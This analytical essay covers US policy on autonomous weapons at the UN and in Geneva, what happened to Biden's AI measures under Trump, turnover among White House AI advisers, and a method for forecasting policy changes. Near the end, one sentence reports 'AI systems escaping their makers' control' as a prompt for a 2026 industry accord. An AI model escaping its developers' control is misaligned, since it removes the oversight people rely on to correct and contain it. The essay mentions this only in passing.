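Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members added a ban on blinding lasers in 1995. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At their review conference in November 2026, most members wanted to open negotiations on a binding agreement. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing law was enough.

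*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) describes a November 4 working paper in which the United States proposed five more years of expert talks aimed at a non-binding text. The United States argued that voluntary rules are quicker to adopt and update, and that they avoid a separate set of laws for countries that ratify a treaty. It added that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy could reduce the risk to civilians.

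None of this was new in 2026:

| Year | President | American position on a binding treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Trump | Opposed; a working paper set out the humanitarian benefits of autonomy in weapons |
| 2021 | Biden | Opposed; proposed a non-binding code of conduct |
| 2024 | Biden | Voted for the UN resolution, but opposed any mandate in it to negotiate a treaty |
| 2026 | Trump | Opposed; proposed five more years of talks on a non-binding text |

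The 2024 entry relies on Human Rights Watch (2024), which reported that the resolution contained no mandate for treaty talks because a few states, "notably the United States", vigorously opposed one. The organization campaigns for a treaty, but it had no reason to exaggerate a Democratic administration's resistance. Biden's diplomats removed what they disliked and voted for the rest, while Trump's voted against the whole text, but their positions on a treaty were almost identical in substance.

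The United States also kept the same preferred forum. In a 2025 statement to the UN, it called the Geneva expert group "the best forum for multilateral work" on these weapons. Geneva suits a government that wants to avoid a treaty, because it has a veto there but not in the General Assembly. In September 2026 the American delegation let the group agree on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step toward talks on a possible treaty.

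The conference ended on November 21 with a compromise. Members told the expert group to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, and the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that they did not commit to binding rules. The group will draft provisions in 2027 and 2028 and only then recommend either a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to the legal news site Jurist.

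The Americans avoided a treaty mandate, as they had under Biden. They had asked for five years of work but accepted two, on a draft that could still become binding. They risked little by agreeing, because the consensus rule gives the next delegation the same veto in 2028. We can learn very little about any American official from the outcome, because Russia also opposed a treaty mandate and could have blocked one alone, even if the United States had dropped its opposition.

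### Organization and money

The largest changes since 2025 are in what the Pentagon buys and how it is organized. Hicks began the shift in August 2023, when she announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Under Hegseth, a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over the work, and the Pentagon asked Congress for far more money for it. The military now plans an Autonomous Warfare Command.

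| Part of the American position | Before 2025 | Since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force since 2012, with a new version in 2023 | The 2023 version still in force in early 2026 |
| A binding treaty | Opposed | Opposed |
| Preferred forum for talks | The Geneva expert group | The Geneva expert group |
| UN resolutions | Yes | No in 2025 |
| Political Declaration | Promoted | Apparently dormant |
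| Tone toward the UN | Reservations about the wording | Rejection of any UN control over AI |
| Organization | Replicator | A dedicated group, with a command planned |

Most of these changes are easy to reverse. The president can change a vote by instruction and the tone in a single speech. The new organization is much harder to undo, and it may matter most to later officials. The 2012 drafters had latitude because no part of the military depended on autonomous weapons. A command would have its own staff, budget and plans, and a later secretary who wanted tighter limits would face opponents like the ones who defended landmines in Korea.

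### Why neither Trump nor his appointees can take the credit

The votes changed after the president and almost all his senior officials had changed together. Two votes therefore have to answer a question that needs four:

| | Biden's appointees | Trump's appointees |
|---|---|---|
| Biden as president | Yes (2024) | Never happened |
| Trump as president | Never happened | No (2025) |

Three explanations fit the two observed combinations of president and appointees equally well. Trump might have insisted on a no vote whoever advised him. His appointees might have chosen it on a question he never considered. Or the appointees might have proposed a vote that only this president would have allowed. Adding more countries or resolutions does not help, because the other combinations remain unobserved. The comparison with other governments places the cause in Washington, but it does not show whether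 the president, his appointees or both were responsible.

The Senate did not confirm Mike Waltz, Trump's ambassador to the UN, until September 2025. Until then a career diplomat, Dorothy Shea, ran the American mission, and in February 2025 the United States voted with Russia against a resolution supporting Ukraine. The break with earlier American voting therefore began before Waltz took office. That leaves Trump, Marco Rubio, who was already secretary of state, and the White House staff as its possible sources.

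On September 24, 2025, Michael Kratsios, a member of that staff and Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Six weeks later, the explanation of vote used similar language, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". Either Kratsios's office supplied the language or both texts drew on the same White House guidance. This is the closest the public record comes to naming someone below Trump who shaped the vote.

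However, Kratsios's career makes it hard to attribute the American position to his personal beliefs. In May 2019 he represented the first Trump administration when it endorsed AI principles drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Trump and Kratsios were again president and adviser in 2025, but by then the American attitude to international principles on AI had hardened. The comparison is imperfect, because the UN, unlike the OECD, includes Russia and China, and the 2019 principles did not concern weapons. Even so, the most likely cause is a change in the circumstances both men faced, and the best candidate is that AI had become far more valuable and a central subject of competition with China.

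Trump's first term is the closest thing to a test of his position with different appointees. In 2019, when he had other secretaries of state and defense, his diplomats in Geneva joined a consensus on 11 guiding principles for autonomous weapons. This suggests that Trump's presence alone does not lead the United States to oppose such measures. But the General Assembly held no vote on military AI in those years, and he had not yet made the subject a priority. If a secretary of state or an adviser changed while Trump remained, and the United States still voted no in the next few votes, the case that the president rather than his appointees determines the vote would be stronger.

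### A minister and a diplomat from smaller countries

New Zealand is a better test because its disarmament minister changed under the same prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, who led the country from 2017 to 2023. Winston Peters, her foreign minister and the leader of another party, was also disarmament minister until the 2020 election, and New Zealand did not back a treaty on autonomous weapons in that time. Phil Twyford of Ardern's Labour Party then took over disarmament. In November 2021, after winning his colleagues' approval, he announced that New Zealand would push for new international law to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

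Ardern is unlikely to have chosen Twyford for his views on autonomous weapons, since he was a minister outside the cabinet who had earlier lost the housing portfolio. A stronger objection to crediting him with the change is that Labour won a majority in 2020 and no longer needed Peters's party, so another Labour minister might have made the same announcement. But Twyford had led the aid charity Oxfam in New Zealand, which gave him more reason than most to take up the cause, and nothing forced the government to act that year.

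New Zealand kept Twyford's position after Labour lost power in 2023, although the new government named no disarmament minister and the post has probably ended. It is listed as a sponsor of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the draft of that year's UN General Assembly resolution, and it was one of seven states that proposed treaty negotiations before the Geneva conference in 2026. New Zealand has no large autonomous weapons program, so Twyford's successors gave up almost nothing by keeping his position.

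Alexander Kmentt, who directs disarmament policy in the Austrian foreign ministry, is a career official with a long record of treaty campaigns. He was one of the main diplomats behind the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) calls him a key figure in the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, which Austria introduced. In April 2024 he also helped bring more than 140 governments to Vienna for a conference on the subject.

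Austria joined Brazil and Chile in proposing negotiations on a binding agreement in 2018, when Kmentt held a post in Brussels, so he did not create its position. His influence is clearer in where governments discuss the issue. Until 2023 they did so mainly in Geneva, under the consensus rule. The Austrian resolutions gave them a second venue, where no government had a veto. Austria kept sponsoring the resolutions after a new chancellor took office in 2025.

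He could not get the larger states to accept more. He told Klare he regretted that the 2024 text limited consultations to two days and focused too little on regulation. American diplomats under Biden had helped keep a treaty mandate out of the text. When seven states, including Austria, proposed negotiations in Geneva two years later, Trump's diplomats raised the same objection.

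## Forecasting AI policy when administrations and advisers change

Knowing how often presidents have reversed their predecessors' decisions helps in forecasting what the next president will do with today's AI policy. Political scientists have counted reversals of executive orders, because the government numbers and publishes those orders. Comparable counts for Pentagon directives or voting instructions are hard to find, so forecasts about those must rely on small samples and on cases like those in earlier sections.

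### How long executive orders last

Most executive orders outlive the president who signed them. Presidents never revoked about 74 percent of the nearly 6,500 orders from 1937 to January 2021, according to *Executive action that lasts*, an article in the *Journal of Public Policy*. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on the limits to unilateral policy change, also counts smaller changes. Presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, revoking 31 percent, amending 21 percent and superseding 9 percent, with some orders in more than one group.

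A forecast needs a deadline, and a lifetime figure doesn't have one. The *Journal of Public Policy* article also estimates the chance that a president revokes an order during the next full presidential term, which is 11 percent on average. Several conditions move that figure:

- It is about 4.5 points higher if the next president comes from the other party.
- It is about 3 points higher if the president's party controlled Congress when he signed the order. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, reasoned that a president who faces a hostile Congress writes more moderate orders, which a successor has less reason to cancel.
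- It is about 6.6 points lower if the order sells, moves or sets aside government property or personnel. Barack Obama recalled certain military equipment from local police in 2015, and the Pentagon scrapped most of it. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the equipment was gone.
- Presidents alter fewer orders when they are unpopular or face an opposing or united Congress, according to *Between Two Fires*. This matters more for revocations than for amendments, which rarely rewrite an order.

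Most executive orders were durable until the early 1950s, but about a fifth have been since the Reagan administration. AI orders mostly set rules and assign tasks, so a successor can cancel them with little practical trouble.

*Persistent Unilateral Action*, which presents a mathematical model, gives another reason some orders last. An order can strengthen the groups that benefit from it, and those groups then make it harder to reverse. Thrower, writing on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment, said more research is needed on how an order's drafting affects its survival.

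By these estimates, Joe Biden's main AI order had roughly a one-in-eight chance of being revoked in the next term. The next president, Donald Trump, came from the other party, but Biden had signed the order while Republicans controlled the House. Trump revoked it on his first day in office.

There are better reasons than one surprise to think the historical rate is now too low. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 obsolete orders in a single document, and these made up about 23 percent of the revocations in Thrower's original data. Without them, presidents revoked their predecessors' orders even less often. The pace has recently risen sharply. In their first years, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once. Biden had signed 162 executive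 orders, so after a change of party the rate is now probably closer to two in five than to one in eight.

### What became of Biden's AI measures

Fifteen measures that Biden's administration or Congress adopted during his term allow a rough comparison between types of policy instrument. A measure counts as kept if its text and use continued, altered if the government rewrote it or quietly stopped using it, and revoked if the government canceled or reversed it. The comparison excludes Trump's own AI orders from 2019 and 2020, which Biden left in force, because presidents seldom revoke their own work.

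| Measure | Instrument | What happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 on AI safety, 2023 | Executive order | Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 | Revoked |
| Executive Order 14141 on AI data centers, 2025 | Executive order | Trump revoked it in July 2025 | Revoked |
| National security memorandum on AI, 2024 | Presidential memorandum | Trump rescinded it in June 2026 | Revoked |
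| Support for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI | UN vote | The United States voted no in 2025 | Revoked |
| Rules for agencies' use of AI, 2024 | Budget office memorandum | New memorandum in April 2025 | Altered |
| Rules for agencies' purchases of AI, 2024 | Budget office memorandum | New memorandum in April 2025 | Altered |
| AI Safety Institute | Office in the Commerce Department | New duties and two new names | Altered |
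| Political Declaration on military AI | Voluntary declaration | Apparently dormant | Altered |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Pentagon directive | Still in force in early 2026 | Kept |
| AI chip controls on China, 2022 and 2023 | Regulation | License requirement kept, review loosened for some chips | Altered |
| Checks on chip factories' customers, 2025 | Regulation | Tightened in November 2026 | Altered |
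| AI diffusion rule, 2025 | Regulation | Unenforced from May 2025, mostly gone by November 2026 | Revoked |
| Limits on American investment in Chinese AI | Regulation | Congress wrote a version into law in December 2025 | Kept |
| Advancing American AI Act, 2022 | Statute | Agencies must still list their uses of AI | Kept |
| Duty to tell Congress about changes to Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Statute | No change | Kept |

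Trump canceled all three presidential documents and reversed the votes, but both statutes survived. Of the four regulations, one stayed the same, two changed and one disappeared. Policies survived more often when more people had to agree to change them.

The budget office's memoranda are the most instructive of the altered measures. The office formally rescinded both, but the replacement on agency use still requires chief AI officers, public lists of AI systems and minimum safeguards for high-risk uses. A forecaster would have been right to predict both that the office would replace Biden's memorandum on agency use and that agencies would still have to test high-risk systems. The national security memorandum is harder to classify. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that Trump's version calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies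 and for protecting the most advanced models from foreign adversaries. Biden's national security memorandum had also called for protecting AI developers from foreign spies.

The sample is far too small to give reliable rates. Even if the three decisions on presidential documents had been independent, the conventional 95 percent interval for the underlying revocation rate would run from 29 to 100 percent, and they were not independent because the same president made all of them. The classification also involves judgment. Counting the budget memoranda as revoked would raise the total from five to seven. Counting the 2023 executive order that began the investment limits separately would add a presidential document that Trump did not cancel.

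Trump needed only a signature to cancel the national security memorandum, yet he left it in place for 17 months. A president's legal power to change a position is therefore a poor guide to when it will change.

### Three departures in 2026

Staff turnover within one administration is a second test of how much advisers matter, because the president stays the same. Several people who worked on AI left Trump's White House and Commerce Department in 2026, and three of the departures are recent and prominent enough to compare.

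Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. The South China Morning Post reported in *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) that he announced on June 6 that he would leave at the end of the month and gave no reason. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, wrote that he had been central to Trump's AI action plan. He also helped negotiate a deal that May in which Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government review new models for 30 days before releasing them. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that Trump signed an order on June 2 asking AI companies for up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models.

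The reviews continued after Krishnan left. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October the Commerce Department had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But Krishnan left after the order was signed, so its survival doesn't show whether the government would have asked for reviews if he had never joined.

The AI Safety Institute had by then become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, again without a public reason (Collins 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). His predecessor, Collin Burns, had lasted less than a week in April. The *Washington Post* reported that officials forced Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

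The center did less in public after Fall left. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to two former officials, officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference, while others thought closer ties to Trump might bring the center more money. The center's $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

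Fall's resignation probably reflected the center's weakness more than it caused it. In June, while he was still in charge, the Commerce Department used an export control order to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the order at the end of the month once Anthropic's safety plan satisfied him. The center did not play a central role in the episode, and it was not among the agencies named in Gold Eagle, a new cybersecurity program that Trump ordered in July. These details come from *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, a July article by 张 (Zhang) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A director with more standing in the department might have kept the center involved, but Lutnick had decided to handle the largest case without it.

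The third departure is too recent to judge. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had coordinated the departments' work on AI for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, so she started around March, when David Sacks left his White House post. On November 6, Trump announced that her deputy, Stephen Miller, would replace her on November 9 (Whisnant 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*).

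Wiles and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had encouraged some oversight of AI companies behind the scenes, Curi reported, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worried that new rules would slow development. If Wiles's support mattered, the reviews should now weaken or stall. The new restrictions on renting AI chips to Chinese companies came out six days after Miller took over, but Trump had approved them on November 5, when Wiles was still chief of staff. Part of her coordinating job had also moved before she left. In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force has 120 days, so its recommendations should come early in 2027.

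None of the three departures clearly changed a national position. This is only weak evidence that advisers do not matter, because no one known to hold opposite views took over any of the three jobs. The same problem arises in Jones and Olken's formula for leaders' deaths.

### A forecasting procedure

The base rates, the 15 measures and the earlier cases suggest the following order of work:

1. Name the instrument. Write the question so that a stranger could settle it from public documents by a fixed date. "Will Trump get tougher on AI?" fails this test, and "Will Trump revoke the June 2026 order by the end of 2027?" passes it.
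2. Take the instrument's base rate. For an executive order, start near 10 percent for one term under the same party and nearer 40 percent after a change of party. For a statute, start at a few percent. Regulations and directives fall between them, and regulations change in detail more often than they disappear.
3. Ask whether the leader already holds the view. A public commitment that predates the appointment should move the forecast a great deal. Trump's promise to reject UN control over AI was a better guide to the 2025 votes than anything his diplomats had said.
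4. Check which departments must consent, along with Congress, allies and companies. Each one that can block a change and has a reason to do so should lower the forecast. Allies defeated "sole purpose" under two presidents who liked it.
5. Adjust for the appointee. The change should usually be small. It can be larger if the leader is undecided and the official controls a necessary step, as Lutnick did with the Entity List, or if the technology is so new that no department has a program to defend.

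Forecasters can keep the adjustments consistent more easily by using odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. At each step the forecaster multiplies the odds by a number above 1 if the evidence makes the event more likely, or below 1 if the evidence makes it less likely, then converts the result back to a probability with *p* = odds/(1 + odds).

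#### A worked example

Suppose the question is whether, by December 31, 2027, the federal government will have stopped asking AI companies to submit their most powerful models for review before release. The answer is yes if Trump revokes the June 2026 order, replaces it with one that drops the request, or has the Commerce Department publicly end the reviews. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Step | Multiplier | Odds | Probability |
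|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | — | 0.176 | 15% |
| The leader's view | 0.8 | 0.141 | 12% |
| Departments and Congress | 0.7 | 0.099 | 9% |
| The appointee | 1.2 | 0.119 | 11% |

The starting figure is a little above the historical 11 percent. Presidents have less reason to revoke their own orders than a predecessor's, but Trump has reversed himself on AI chips several times, and a voluntary program is easy to drop.

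Trump's own view lowers the forecast slightly. He signed the order, and in September he and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But his commitment may be shallow. Scott Kupor, co-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, told Curi that it was told to avoid holding up innovation while finding a safe path forward.

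No department could stop Trump from ending the reviews, and Sacks and Michael might welcome that. But Bessent supports the reviews, and Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts more congressional oversight in the coming year. Ending the reviews would give the new committee chairs an obvious subject for a hearing.

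The last step accounts for Miller's appointment. Wiles was one of the reviews' supporters, so her departure makes them somewhat more vulnerable. Miller's opinion of the reviews is not publicly known. A multiplier of 1.2 is roughly in line with the modest effect that one very different adviser had in the study of presidents' meetings. The appointment changes this forecast by two percentage points, which is less than the forecaster's likely error at any of the other steps.

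The starting rate would be much higher, at about 40 percent, for a forecast of whether a Democratic president would revoke the order in 2029. The president's view would then matter most, since a Democrat might replace the order to get stricter reviews.

#### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 11 percent forecast would score 0.012 if the reviews continue and 0.79 if they end. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. A single score is almost no evidence of skill, so judging a forecaster requires many questions and a comparison, such as the score from forecasting the base rate alone.

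Forecasters can also use scores to test whether knowing about appointees improves their forecasts. They record the probability before and after the fifth step, for as many questions as possible, and score both. If the later probabilities score no better, the appointee adjustments are adding noise.

The sample this takes depends on the size of the adjustments. Suppose the adjusted forecast is exactly right, with true probability *q*, and differs from the unadjusted one by *d*. The expected gain in the Brier score is *d*² per question, and the standard deviation of the gain is 2*d*√(*q*(1 − *q*)). The average gain will be two standard errors above zero once the number of questions reaches about

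*n* = 16*q*(1 − *q*)/*d*²

Detecting a shift from 9 to 11 percent requires a sample of about 3,900 questions, while detecting a shift from 10 to 30 percent requires 84. Forecasters could therefore find out within a few years whether some appointees have a large effect, but they could not realistically ask enough questions to detect a small one.

Journalists' predictions about appointments are often too vague to score. Political Wire's *Stephen Miller Shuts Door On Big Business* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's claim that Miller's promotion sets the stage for "more direct confrontation with business", but any dispute with a company might count. A testable prediction would be that the government will publicly order an American company to withdraw an AI model before the end of 2027, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June.

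### When events matter more than people

The main objection to this procedure is that AI may change too fast for precedents or personalities to matter much. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Less than 17 months later, he asked companies to let the government assess their models before release. A forecaster who relied on Trump's stated views would have missed this change.

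The shift surprised the industry. Opposition came quickly, Combs (2026) reported that June in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*. Executives who had backed Trump's deregulation plans called his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to a Politico story that Constantin (2026) summarized in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*.

The personnel changes offer one explanation, since Sacks, the best-known skeptic of regulation in the White House, left in March and the early-access agreement followed in May. But Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model in April because of its hacking ability, and *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws. Unlike Sacks's departure, this new capability explains why the government turned to security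 reviews in particular. Events also seem to have prompted the September accord, since Trump asked companies to police themselves after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control.

An older precedent for this view is the limits on computer exports, which rose with the technology regardless of who was in office. Forecasters should expect that any rule with a technical threshold will normally be revised.

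Events explain when these decisions were made better than they explain what form they took. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make reporting compulsory. By contrast, Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes Trump's order as creating a voluntary framework. Kupor defended the lighter approach, arguing that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Another president facing the same models might well have asked Congress for a law.

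A forecaster can include events by estimating the chance that one happens and how the government would then react. If *E* is a serious and widely reported AI incident, then

P(change) = P(*E*) × P(change | *E*) + (1 − P(*E*)) × P(change | no *E*)

The opposite question about the same reviews is whether the government will make them compulsory by the end of 2027. If, again for illustration, the chance of such an incident is 50 percent, and the probability that the government makes the reviews compulsory is 30 percent after an incident and 5 percent otherwise, the forecast is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 17.5 percent. With these numbers, an incident changes the probability by 25 percentage points, compared with two points for Miller's appointment in the earlier example. The weakness of the method is that P(*E*) is a guess, and there is no record to check it against, as there is for executive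 orders.
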